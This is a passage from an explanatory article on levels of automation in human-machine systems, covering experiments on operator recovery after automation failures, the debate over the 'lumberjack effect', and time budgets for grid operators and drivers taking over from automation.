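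If the deadline is shorter than the time a person needs, only levels 8, 9 and 10 can produce a response in time, and a computer selects that response at all three. Endsley and Kaber found limited time among the features shared by all four kinds of work, but none of their columns concerns time, so a designer has to find out separately how long the operator needs and how long the situation allows.

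### Approval and veto in Endsley's earlier levels

Endsley had already proposed a shorter scheme in 1987, for expert systems in advanced cockpits. (An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists.) It had five levels, which differ in whether the pilot or the system may suggest, concur, veto, decide or act:

| Level in 1987 | What the system does | What the pilot does |
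|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Suggests | Decides and acts |
| Consensual AI | Decides, and acts if the pilot agrees | Concurs |
| Monitored AI | Decides, and acts unless the pilot objects | Vetoes |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Nothing |

These levels are cruder in most respects. They do not show who thinks of the options, and none has the pilot decide and the machine carry out the decision. But they separate approval from veto, which the ten-level table does not. In that table, consent falls under "both" in the selecting column at level 6, and the nearest thing to a veto is the operator's freedom to step in at level 9. Level 9 would include both a computer that counts down sixty seconds before switching, which gives the grid operator a chance to prevent a mistake, and one that switches at once, which the operator can only reverse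 afterwards.

Designers still have to make these distinctions. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) worked out how an operator might supervise a fleet of uncrewed naval boats, using an eight-level scale from NASA and giving each step of a decision its own level. In their design, software gathers and interprets the sensor data and ranks the possible actions, and the operator can overrule the ranking. The boats carry out routine manoeuvres, such as avoiding each other, without permission, and the operator can override these afterwards where physically possible. Actions that affect safety or could escalate a conflict need human approval, and the crew can lock particular tasks to this mode before a mission.

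There is little evidence for the design so far. Two naval experts tried two interfaces, each built on a single level of automation, in a scenario that grew steadily more urgent. They did not prefer either interface throughout. Two other experts assessed the version that mixed levels, and the evaluations supported using different levels for different steps.

In the mode that van Tuijn and colleagues call "human-approved execution", the software acts when the operator agrees or when a visible countdown runs out. In Endsley's 1987 terms, this is a veto. If the operator is dealing with another boat when the countdown ends, the software will carry out an action that the operator has neither looked at nor approved.

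## What happened when the levels were tested?

Kaber and Endsley expected people to take over faster after an automation failure if they had been doing part of the work. Experiments support this best for people who help carry out the action. The evidence is weaker for people who only choose the action, and most of it comes from short simulations, often with students.

### A navigation task with an expert system

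In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, which then failed. People who had worked with the system took longer to make decisions after the failure, and the delays were associated with low situation awareness.

People may slow down in this way because their skills fade, because they trust the machine and stop watching it, or because they miss the feedback that comes from working the controls. They may also become passive, following the computer's reasoning instead of doing their own. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passivity was the most likely reason for the lost awareness, and found that the loss depended heavily on how much control people had kept.

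Navigating by expert system is mostly a matter of deciding, so this experiment gives some support for leaving people a part in decision selection.

### Thirty students at ten levels

The main test of the ten levels resembled a simple video game. Thirty university students watched boxes of different sizes and colours move at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. They earned points for clearing a box and lost points when one reached the centre. A half-cleared box earned nothing, and there were too many boxes to clear them all, so the students had to decide which to let go.

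Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for one minute. In the other two the screen froze three times, and the student answered questions about what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next. There were 180 failures in all, or eighteen per level if they were split equally. That is enough to detect large differences between levels, but small ones could easily be missed.

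While the automation was working, the students gained most from help with action implementation. They dealt with considerably more boxes under action support and batch processing (levels 2 and 3) than by hand, and they did better at these levels than at those where the computer also helped to generate or select options. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* tested five levels with thirty people who also had to watch a set of gauges, and performance was again best under batch processing.

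Performance fell when the student and the computer generated options together. Kaber and Endsley suggested that generating options may have overloaded the students. This is hard to accept, because the students did better at levels 2 and 3, where they generated all the options themselves. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that performance was also worse when options were generated jointly than when the computer generated them alone. Sharing the task therefore seems to have been the problem, perhaps because students had to read the computer's list as well as think up their own. Bainbridge had described a similar problem in operators who made every decision themselves and then checked the computer's.

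Who selected the decision made little difference. Levels 5, 6 and 8 differ only in whether the person selects, the person and computer share the job, or the computer selects. Levels 7 and 9 also differ only in who selects. Kaber and Endsley found no significant difference in the number of boxes dealt with in either comparison. The 1999 account reports a slight improvement when the computer selected.

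Letting people keep decision selection may have almost no drawback in a game where choosing a box takes a moment, but the experiment did not test choices that take minutes.

The ranking also depends on how performance is measured. Students let the most boxes reach the centre when they worked by hand, and the fewest at levels 7 and 8. Someone who clears many easy boxes can still miss the urgent ones. In a time-critical system, missed deadlines usually matter more than total work done, and students missed fewer deadlines at the more automated levels than at levels 2 and 3.

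### Recovering from a failure

After the computer failed, students recovered control faster, and then cleared more boxes by hand, if they had been handling boxes one at a time. They did worst after batch processing and automated decision making (levels 3 and 8), where they lined up boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley thought these students were concentrating on future boxes and so overlooked what was happening at the time, including the computer's failure.

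In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a set of slides from 2000, Endsley called this condition the "most out-of-the-loop". The slides chart the average recovery time at each level on a scale from 0 to 30, with no unit. Seconds seems likely, because the failures lasted a minute. If so, some students may have needed much of that minute to start working properly again.

The results do not support the 1999 account's broader conclusion that removing people from implementation harms recovery. The computer did all the implementing at levels 3 and 5 through 10, but recovery was slowest at levels 3 and 8. Queueing seems to have caused much of the delay. For example, an operator who has sent off twenty switching commands may be thinking about the evening peak when the sixth command fails. If queueing is the cause, a designer could help by limiting how far ahead people can plan, without giving them back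 the manual work.

The Level 3 results also weaken the case for having people keep only the decision. Students at that level generated every option and selected every box themselves, but they were still among the slowest to recover when they had to take over.

The study can't show what happens when people keep only the action, because at every level where they helped carry out an action, they also chose it. The good recovery under action support could therefore have come from acting, or from choosing and acting together.

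### Understanding without readiness

In situation awareness, the levels differed significantly only on comprehension questions, such as which boxes had priority and which were finished. Students understood these things better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer selected or helped select, than at any other level, including manual control. They also reported a lower workload when the computer selected. Kaber and Endsley thought that students who had to monitor, generate options and select had too little time left to look at the boxes.

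The table compares four of the levels.

| Level | Who selects | Who implements | Recovery after a failure | Understanding of the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Action support | Human | Both | Among the better levels | Worse |
| 3. Batch processing | Human | Computer | One of the two worst | Worse |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Computer | Not among the two worst | Better |
| 8. Automated decision making | Computer | Computer | One of the two worst | Better |

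The theory behind the levels holds that involvement keeps people aware and that awareness lets them take over quickly. The students' results are a problem for this theory because students understood the boxes better at level 8 than at level 2 but recovered more slowly. In the navigation experiment, by contrast, poor awareness and slow decisions went together.

One possible explanation is that the questions were about the boxes, and a student may know which box is most urgent without noticing that the computer has stopped clearing them. Workload could matter too. In a game with more boxes than anyone can clear, letting the computer select them frees time to look around, but in a quieter task it may leave a person with little reason to look.

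### Pilots who kept the trigger

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested experienced people instead of students. The twelve pilots had between about 100 and 5,500 hours of flying time, with an average of 1,183. In a single-seat simulator they had to do three jobs at once:

- follow a marked path through the air;
- reset warning lights and gauges that strayed from normal, about twice a minute;
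- find targets on the ground, about one a minute, and fire the right weapon for each target's shape.

The pilots always did the first two jobs by hand. In three four-minute trials they did the targeting by hand as well. In a six-minute trial with partial automation, the computer found and identified each target and selected a weapon, then waited for the pilot to check its work and fire. In another six-minute trial the computer also fired. With partial automation, the pilots therefore still approved the computer's work and took the final action, but they could not choose freely among options.

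Pilots who kept the trigger responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average, against 3.81 seconds when the computer fired. They flew less accurately, however. Tracking of the flight path was best under full automation, worse under partial automation and worst by hand. (The averages printed in the text, 1.19 for manual control and 1.37 for automation, would mean that manual tracking was better. The abstract, the chart and the discussion all contradict this, so the two figures are probably swapped.)

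Both differences between partial and full automation were only just statistically significant. The test statistics were 2.28 for the gauges and 2.25 for tracking, and the usual threshold with twelve pilots is 2.20. Neither form of automation significantly changed the response to the gauges compared with manual control. The pilots' workload ratings did not differ either, although Hancock had expected full automation to be more stressful because pilots would be responsible for something they could not control.

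Hancock attributes the half-second to where the pilots were looking. A computer that fires by itself has to be watched, so pilots kept their eyes on the centre of the display and were slower to notice the gauges at the side. When the computer had to wait for their approval, they could look away without it firing. This is a reason to require approval besides the usual one of catching mistakes, and it applies well beyond aircraft. A grid operator can turn to another alarm for a minute if the software will do nothing in the meantime, although the overloaded line then has to wait too.

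The experiment may exaggerate this effect. Hancock warned the pilots that they would have to report how many targets the fully automated system had destroyed correctly, which gave them an extra reason to watch it. Pilots without that warning might have looked at the gauges sooner and missed more of the computer's mistakes.

Hancock concludes from these results that pilots should keep final control over weapon release. Responding half a second faster on a side task is weak evidence for such a large conclusion, especially since flying, which pilots treat as their most important job, got worse. Hancock acknowledges that it is hard to say how much tracking error a faster response to a gauge would justify.

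The scripted mistakes are a better argument for partial automation. On the last target of each automated trial, the computer selected the wrong weapon. Under full automation, the pilots were good at spotting this, and only one miscounted the correct hits, but the computer had already fired. Under partial automation, they could refuse the computer's choice. However, the design did not allow a statistical comparison of targeting accuracy, because full automation left no pilot performance to measure. The available targeting scores were close to perfect.

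Hancock found fewer differences between conditions than earlier studies with undergraduates had, and warned that some of what researchers believe about automation may come from temporary effects in non-professionals. This warning applies to the box-clearing experiment.

### Is the choice worth keeping?

*Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) summarises an experiment on military engagement decisions that better supports leaving selection to people. Participants chose which targets to engage, first without help and then with automation of varying reliability. Reliable automation made them faster but not significantly more accurate. When highly reliable automation failed, accuracy fell further if it had been helping with the decision than if it had only supplied information. Less reliable automation made performance worse whether it helped with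 the decision or only supplied information.

This suggests that a designer can automate information gathering more safely than decision selection. But the participants still made the final decision, and that did not protect them from a bad recommendation when the advice was usually right. A grid operator whose software has proposed the right remedy a hundred times will probably accept the next one, even at a level where "a human selects".

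The value of keeping people involved in action also depends on how often the automation fails. *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021) compared a robot that navigated by itself with one that the user steered with assistance. The self-navigating robot gave better results on the simple task, but people did better when they steered on the complex task, where the automation failed more often. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and reported a similar difference between routine work and failures.

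Awareness again did not explain the result. On the complex task, people were more aware of the situation with the self-navigating robot, apparently because they could spot obstacles more easily, but they performed worse with it. As in the box-clearing game, having time to look around did not make people better at dealing with failures. Designers who use awareness scores to judge readiness could therefore choose the wrong level of automation.

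The experiments support keeping people involved in implementation if they will have to take over by hand. They give less support for keeping people involved in selection for that purpose, because the students who selected everything and then queued it recovered badly. Human selection may still be worth keeping for other reasons, such as preventing an irreversible mistake, but a designer would need to show that the person has the time and knowledge to catch one.

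### Games and real emergencies

In the box-clearing game, each box had its own deadline, a late response was worthless, and the students could not save everything. A grid operator with three overloaded lines, or an air-defence crew with several incoming missiles, must also decide quickly what to give up. The game is probably a fair model of that kind of triage.

The experiments are less well suited to modeling rare emergencies. Failures took up three minutes of every ten-minute trial in which they occurred, so the students had good reason to expect another soon, whereas operators of reliable equipment may wait months for one. Ten minutes is also too short for people to lose a skill or become as bored as they would on a night shift. The experiments therefore probably understate how badly people take over from automation. But the students were beginners, and trained operators might recover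 faster.

The students never had to work out what had gone wrong. When the automation failed, the boxes were still visible, and the students already knew how to clear them. In many real emergencies, diagnosis takes most of the time. Endsley describes the minutes before the 1995 crash near Cali, when the crew accepted a change of runway and had to reprogram the flight computer. They wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with an R. But in the computer's database, R stood for a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned away from Cali.

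The crew took more than a minute to notice that they were off course, and several more minutes trying to understand why. They turned back towards Cali but kept descending, apparently without realising how close the mountains were, until the alarm sounded. The pilots had selected the destination themselves and left the computer to carry out the turn, much as students did at level 3, but the students could see their deadline approaching and the pilots could not.

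The level of automation in the box-clearing game also stayed the same until something failed, whereas a real crew can often change it. Kaber and Endsley (2004) later examined this possibility in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*.

A designer cannot work out a safe deadline from any of these results, because the experimenters reported averages for each level and did not shorten the available time step by step to find the point at which taking over became useless. If a person needs twenty seconds to recover, the delay hardly matters when a power line will disconnect in ten minutes. But a level that cuts recovery from twenty seconds to ten doesn't help if the deadline is five seconds.

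## Do the levels predict anything outside the laboratory?

The experiments disagree about who recovers best when automation fails, and each one tested a few people on a simplified task. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 of them and concluded that more automation improves results while it works but makes people worse at taking over when it fails. This is probably right for students in laboratories, though the claim about taking over rests on few experiments. Nobody has yet shown whether it holds for trained crews doing their own jobs.

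### Pooling 18 experiments

The experimenters used different tasks and scales, so nobody could compare their level numbers directly. Onnasch and colleagues instead ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation, which counts both higher levels and later stages. Software that only raises an alarm about the power line ranks below software that also predicts when the line will disconnect, which ranks below software that also picks the remedy. If one system analyses everything but selects nothing, and another analyses a little and selects a little, neither is clearly more automated. None of the 18 experiments compared such systems.

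The next step was to measure how closely performance followed the ranking, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. Suppose an experimenter tests three versions of the grid software, A, B and C, where A is the least automated and C the most. That gives three pairs: A with B, A with C, and B with C. Tau is the number of pairs in which the more automated version does better, minus the number in which it does worse, divided by the total number of pairs. If the more automated version does better in all three pairs, tau is 3/3 = 1. If it does better in two and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, and if it does worse in all three, tau is −1.

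Onnasch and colleagues counted a pair as a tie unless the difference was statistically significant, and ties change the divisor in tau. If C beats both A and B, and A and B tie, tau is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. The divisor uses the 3 pairs that differ in automation and the 2 that differ in performance.

This method can combine very different experiments, but it discards the size of every effect. A version that saves the operator one second scores the same as one that saves a minute, and a real difference that a small experiment fails to detect scores zero. The table gives the averages across experiments. The p values are from one-tailed tests, which check only for an effect in the expected direction.

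| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 | Better |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 | .031 | Worse |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 | Perhaps lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 | Lower, but only just significant |

Wickens and others call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Only the gain in routine performance is fairly certain. It is also the least surprising result, since few companies would install automation that made routine work worse.

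The workload result is weaker than reported, because its t value, −1.284 from twelve experiments, corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11, not .056. One of the twelve values may also have the wrong sign. It shows workload rising steeply with automation in the ten-level experiment, although Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer selected. If the sign is wrong, the true average is further from zero.

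In the ten-level experiment, the level of automation had almost no correlation with return-to-manual performance (tau = .025). Students recovered worst at levels 3 and 8, so a designer could not have predicted from the level number alone who would recover well.

### The line before decision selection

Onnasch and colleagues also thought the harm appears mainly when automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. They argued that people who still choose the action stay aware enough to take over. They therefore advised designers who worry about failures to keep people at least partly involved in both decision selection and action implementation.

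Six of the 18 experiments compared systems on both sides of that line. In these six, the average tau for routine performance was .68. Only two of the six measured return-to-manual performance, so its average tau of −.90, which would make the trade-off almost perfect, comes from just two values, −.816 and −1.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran both experiments, with students as participants. The two results also account for much of the overall finding about failures. The other seven experiments average about −.17.

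Two experiments may be right, and the explanation is plausible, but the students who chose every box at level 3 and then recovered slowly are evidence against it. Onnasch and colleagues found the pattern by searching the data afterwards and warned that their statistical power was low. A grid company that leaves the choice of remedy to its operator for this reason alone is relying on weak evidence.

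They had stronger grounds for rejecting the advice that medium levels of automation are best, because they found no threshold below which more automation improved routine performance without worsening recovery.

### Licensed operators and a stuck valve

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning had spent years studying operators in realistic nuclear simulators. In their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

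The four experiments do not show a consistent trade-off. Airline pilots did better with more automation. Air traffic controllers and a group of active-duty military personnel showed no effect on any measure. The fourth group, who were working outside their expertise, did worse with more automation even in routine work. Only the experiment on controllers tested how well people took over by hand.

This is a fair objection to applying the pooled results to a control room, but it does not show that trained people are unaffected. The experiment with military personnel outside their field had six participants, and the other military experiment had three for each level of automation. With so few people, both experiments would probably have found no significant difference even if the levels mattered.

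Experiments with students can sometimes be a good guide, too. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks. It then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator, and the results supported the earlier findings. This is encouraging for research with novices in general, but it doesn't settle whether the effects of automation carry over.

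In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) describe better data of their own, from four older simulator studies that they reanalysed. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Judging from the reported statistics, this study had only about six participants, who worked alone instead of in crews.

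Another of the four, from 2002, became the centre of the dispute. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports it in full. Eight licensed crews worked through procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. They worked at one of four degrees of automation, the lowest of which gave them no computer help. The crews began by testing the valves that relieve pressure in the plant, and one valve stuck open. They were supposed to close a second valve behind it, and to close it again when later disturbances, and finally an automatic reactor shutdown, brought the faulty valve back into use.

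More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the stuck valve or reduce their workload. Their situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

### Was it a proper test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation) that the study had not properly tested the effect. The lumberjack effect concerns people who lose the automation they depend on, but these crews dealt with a broken valve while their automation still worked. More help from a working computer might well make people better at dealing with a broken valve.

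On the power line, working software can suggest another route if a switch jams, but if the software crashes, the operator has to find one unaided. The simulator study was closer to the jammed switch, but its procedure software could not continue past the stuck valve, so the crews had to step in. Endsley, who otherwise sided with Wickens, accepted the valve as a realistic failure, since much automation fails because of the equipment around it. Both sides have a point, but the study does not show what happens when the computer fails or gives bad advice.

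Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness. After each run, the operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. The objection seems right, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had practical reasons for using the measure, since stopping a realistic simulation to ask questions disrupts the work. Still, the rise in awareness is not strong evidence against the lumberjack effect.

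Although the crews' measured performance did not get worse with more automation, they reported poorer cooperation with the machine and more of the difficulties that researchers associate with being out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar software. Either interpretation could be correct.

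The remaining objections were that the study had only eight crews and did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after a failure. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation gave ample statistical power. They still found no effect on response time or task performance, and kept their sceptical conclusion. The added data largely answer the objection about the small sample, but could not provide the missing comparison with routine work.

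Endsley raised another problem in 2024: each crew met a stuck valve in all four conditions, so they were probably no longer surprised after the first one. This weakens the study as a model of rare emergencies, and it weakens the box-clearing experiment at least as much.

Endsley also argued that the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability, so a few experiments that do not find it do not refute it. Endsley cited 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and classed 58 per cent of them as involving operators who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These cases show that experienced crews do get into this kind of trouble, but not that the trouble grows with the degree of automation, because the list leaves out the flights on which the same equipment worked or the crew coped.

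Wickens and colleagues themselves call the effect in real work settings an open question. A designer can reasonably assume that working automation will improve routine performance, but should test for other effects with the actual crew and software, including a trial in which the software fails.

### Work that the levels leave out

Better experiments might not support the levels if the idea behind them is wrong. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that designers who allocate functions make the mistake of treating a machine as a simple substitute for a person. As Hollnagel pointed out, a new machine changes the tasks that remain. It also creates new work, because somebody has to set it up, follow what it is doing and notice when it goes wrong.

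When software starts to choose remedies for the power line, the operator has to judge remedies they did not devise, which is a different skill from choosing. In Endsley and Kaber's table, "computer" replaces "human" under selecting, but no column records this judging. Two programs at the same level could leave the operator with very different jobs if one shows its reasons and the other shows only a button. This would help explain why the level predicts so little.

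Real control rooms also contain many automatic devices. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, observe that the older models seem to assume one automation at one level. In air traffic control, for example, a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft adds a window to the controller's screens without removing anything. The controller then has to decide, possibly in a hurry, which source to look at.

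Jamieson and Skraaning had the same difficulty when they tried to check ratings from a 1998 study, in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six nuclear scenarios by level of automation. They tried to reproduce the classification by measuring how often and for how long the plant's automatic devices had been active, but they could get almost any answer depending on the formula. A theory that predicts performance from the level of automation is hard to test in a working plant if expert ratings and device measurements don't give the same level.

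Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that defined levels of automation as a simple ladder for their pilots, then gave them up. The airlines found that no such ladder existed, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer on and off in many combinations. They rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

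Engineers who automate oil drilling were more critical. At a workshop in 2014, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger said a technical group had gone over the levels proposed by Sheridan and Verplank and by Endsley and Kaber at five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

Silence in a room is weaker evidence than a survey, and the airlines were using levels to instruct pilots, not to design aircraft. Still, the levels were meant to help these kinds of people. Car makers are the obvious exception, since their industry has adopted a standard set of levels for automated driving. But those levels exclude automatic emergency braking, which acts when a driver has the least time.

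### Kaber's and Endsley's defences

In a 2018 reassessment of the ten levels, Kaber conceded that the experiments conflict, that researchers should move to more realistic work, and that a theory of levels has little value to designers if it does not match what people do. He proposed describing in more detail how people respond at each level. He still defended the levels as handy and as the best that human-factors researchers could offer until someone produced a replacement.

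Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would make the predictions more accurate, and saw no reason why critics should have to supply a replacement before anyone could reject a failed theory. They joked that the idea was still in its infancy after 65 years. This is a little unfair, because they were counting from Fitts's list of 1951, and Sheridan and Verplank did not publish their levels until 1978. But their main argument is sound. A designer may be better off testing in a simulator without a forecast than relying on a forecast that is often wrong.

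By the next year, Kaber had given the levels a smaller role. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) sorted the available methods by the project stage at which they help, and placed the ten levels at the start, when designers list possible ways to divide the work and make a first guess at the results. Designers use other methods for detailed design, testing and operation.

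According to Kaber's summary, Endsley similarly thinks the levels are useful but now treats the level of automation as one variable in a broader model, along with the display and the way people interact with the machine.

These uses are sensible, and levels also remain a convenient way to set up an experiment. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared two of them in a simulated nuclear emergency. But Endsley and Kaber originally hoped for a way to choose the option that would keep people ready to take over, and a vocabulary for listing the options is much less than that.

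### Designing the power line for interdependence

Johnson and colleagues complain that rival approaches, from function allocation to adaptive automation, all use levels to decide who does what. They would start with interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other during the work. Kaber includes their method, coactive design, among those for the later stages of a project.

A designer who works by levels might put the grid software at level 6, where the operator consents to the computer's choice or picks another remedy. A designer who works by interdependence would break the job into pieces, such as noticing the overload, predicting its course, finding remedies, choosing one, operating each switch and confirming the result. For each piece, the designer would ask who could do it, who could help, and what each would need to know from the other.

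Suppose the operator knows that a hospital's backup generator is out for repair, but the software has no record of it. The designer would give the operator a way to enter this as soon as they learn it, perhaps hours before any overload, so that the software never offers a remedy that blacks out the hospital. At level 6 the operator could still reject such a remedy, but would have to spot the problem while the line was heating up.

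The software also has to inform the operator. It can calculate that a neighbouring line will overload four minutes after the switching, so the screen should show this beside the remedy. If the sixth of twenty switches jams, the software should stop, show which switch jammed and what it will do next, and let the operator telephone the substation while it continues with any steps that are still safe. This display is meant to prevent the kind of lapse that may have slowed the students at level 3.

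None of these features changes the level, because the computer still helps to select the remedy and does all the switching. The method gives the designer a list of things to build and test, which is more useful than a level number, but it doesn't predict how much faster the operator will recover. It also takes more effort, because somebody has to work through every piece of the job and every way it can fail. Jamieson and Skraaning warned against replacing the levels with another single idea, such as teamwork, and interdependence would need the same realistic testing.

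Cooperation also takes time, which a list of dependencies does not measure. Lundberg and Johansson include it by charting an episode along a timeline and marking the points at which the person or the machine can perceive something, decide and act. In the ten-minute overload, the operator would have time to read the forecast, ask for a different remedy and deal with the jammed switch. With ten seconds before the line disconnected, the warning about the hospital would help only if the operator had already entered it.

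## When is a person too slow?

A person is too slow for a step if they would miss the deadline too often. Designers can estimate how often by comparing the time available with the time the person needs, but they need to know how much that second time varies as well as its average.

### The time budget

The time required has five parts:

time required = noticing + understanding + choosing + acting + the machinery's response

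The equipment's response time is easy to forget. A switch takes time to open and a car takes time to stop, whether a person or a computer gives the command. A person can keep a step only if the total, including this response time, is less than the time available.

Suppose the grid operator can start a switching sequence with one click. On average the operator takes 10 seconds to notice the overload, 40 to understand it, 25 to choose a remedy and 5 to click, and the switches then take 20 seconds. (These figures are invented, like the others for the power line.) The total is 100 seconds, so if the line will disconnect in two minutes, the operator seems to have 20 seconds to spare.

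But some responses take much longer than average. An operator can save only a few seconds by noticing an alarm early, but can lose minutes by misreading it. Suppose that the operator's own 80 seconds vary with a standard deviation of 50 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, a common curve for times with a long tail on the slow side. The designer then needs to know this probability:

share in time = P(operator's time ≤ time available − machinery's time)

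The switches need 20 of the 120 seconds, so the operator has to click within 100. On this curve, operators do this about 75 per cent of the time. The line would disconnect in about one overload in four, even though the average response is 20 seconds early. To succeed 99 per cent of the time, the operator would need a deadline of about four minutes and forty seconds.

| Deadline | Time left for the operator | Share in time | What the operator could keep |
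|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | None | None | Neither selection nor implementation |
| 2 minutes | 100 seconds | About 75% | Selection, if the company accepts the misses |
| 20 minutes | 19 minutes 40 seconds | Nearly all | Both, even if implementing means telephoning power stations |

If the company had only ten seconds, a computer that chose a remedy instantly would also be too late, because the switches alone take twenty seconds. The company would need faster machinery or a faster remedy, such as automatically cutting power to some customers.

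Whether the operator is too slow in the two-minute case depends on the alternative. Missing one overload in four may be acceptable if the computer would choose a harmful remedy more often than that. The company could also help the operator understand the problem sooner with a better display. If this cut the operator's average from 80 seconds to 50, and the spread shrank in proportion, the operator would be late about one time in fifteen. Automating the click would save five seconds at most. But if the operator had to telephone power stations instead of clicking, almost every response would be late, so a computer would have to implement the remedy.

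When the operator has twenty minutes, the curve predicts fewer than one late click in a million. That estimate isn't credible because the curve leaves out rare events, such as the operator being out of the room or the alarm being broken. These events cause most of the misses when there is plenty of time.

### Bainbridge's rule for fast failures

Bainbridge reached similar conclusions for industrial plants without calculating probabilities. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, a machine should do it. Other systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot just stop, so a person or machine has to stabilise them. People can shut a process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening.

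Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within a few seconds required a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If designers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, "the process should not be built". The example was a pressurised water reactor, a common type of nuclear reactor. Keeping the operator more involved would not help, because the earlier readings would give no warning of such a failure.

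This is a strict rule, and it seems right for plants where a failure could kill many people, but it does not specify how reliable the automatic response must be. Designers sometimes have a third choice, which is to change the process so that it fails more slowly. For example, a grid company could carry less current on each line in normal operation. If one line failed, its neighbours would then be less overloaded and take longer to overheat.

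When operators have between a few seconds and several minutes to respond, they may be able to gain more time with actions they have practised until they hardly need to think. For example, the grid operator might have rehearsed cutting power to a group of factories that have agreed to it. If the operator does this within fifteen seconds of the alarm, the line cools a little and stays connected for twelve minutes instead of two, which is long enough to choose a proper remedy. The factories lose power, perhaps unnecessarily.

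Bainbridge attached the conditions that operators practise frequently on a realistic simulator and that designers understand the possible failures well enough to have covered every category. If a person can't perform all the actions in time, a machine should do some and a highly practised operator the rest.

The second condition is hard to meet because, as Bainbridge noted, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. An operator who faces one may quickly carry out a rehearsed action and make things worse, so the best actions to rehearse are those that do little harm if the operator has misread the fault.

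### How long drivers take

Researchers have timed drivers more thoroughly than most other operators, because car makers need to know how much warning to give drivers before they must take back control from a self-steering car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a takeover request or a visible hazard to the driver's first response, such as braking, steering or pressing a button.

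Drivers took 2.72 seconds to respond on average, but the averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a sixty-second countdown. Those drivers could probably have responded sooner. In experiments that compared long and short warnings, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer with the long warning, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they used the extra time to check their mirrors and settle into position. Designers therefore cannot treat a time measured under a relaxed deadline as the least time a driver needs.

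A fast response can also be a bad one. In several experiments, drivers given little warning acted before the deadline but braked or steered dangerously hard. They may have skipped some of the work of understanding the situation and choosing a response.

Conditions that slowed drivers down also tended to make their times more variable (the correlation between average and spread was r = 0.82), so a slow condition is worse than its average suggests. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and say that nobody should use their averages to set a safe warning time.

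The average response times are probably too low for surprised drivers. They exclude drivers who never responded. In most of the studies, each person also drove under several conditions, and people responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. A driver whose car has steered itself without trouble for a year would not have had that practice.

Nearly all these experiments took place in simulators. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported from real cars. The drivers may have been quicker because the danger was real, or because they were testing the cars and expected to intervene.

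After touching the brake, a driver still needs time to avoid the obstacle, so Liang and colleagues define the time budget as the takeover time plus a buffer. From experiments that recommended a warning time, they calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, for a total of about 8.7 seconds. The recommended warning times ranged from 5 to 15 seconds.

These figures are less informative than they look, because in eight of the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended warning was at least as long as the longest one tested. The six-second buffer may therefore depend largely on which times the experimenters tried. A warning can also be too long, because drivers who get a request very early may take it for a false alarm.

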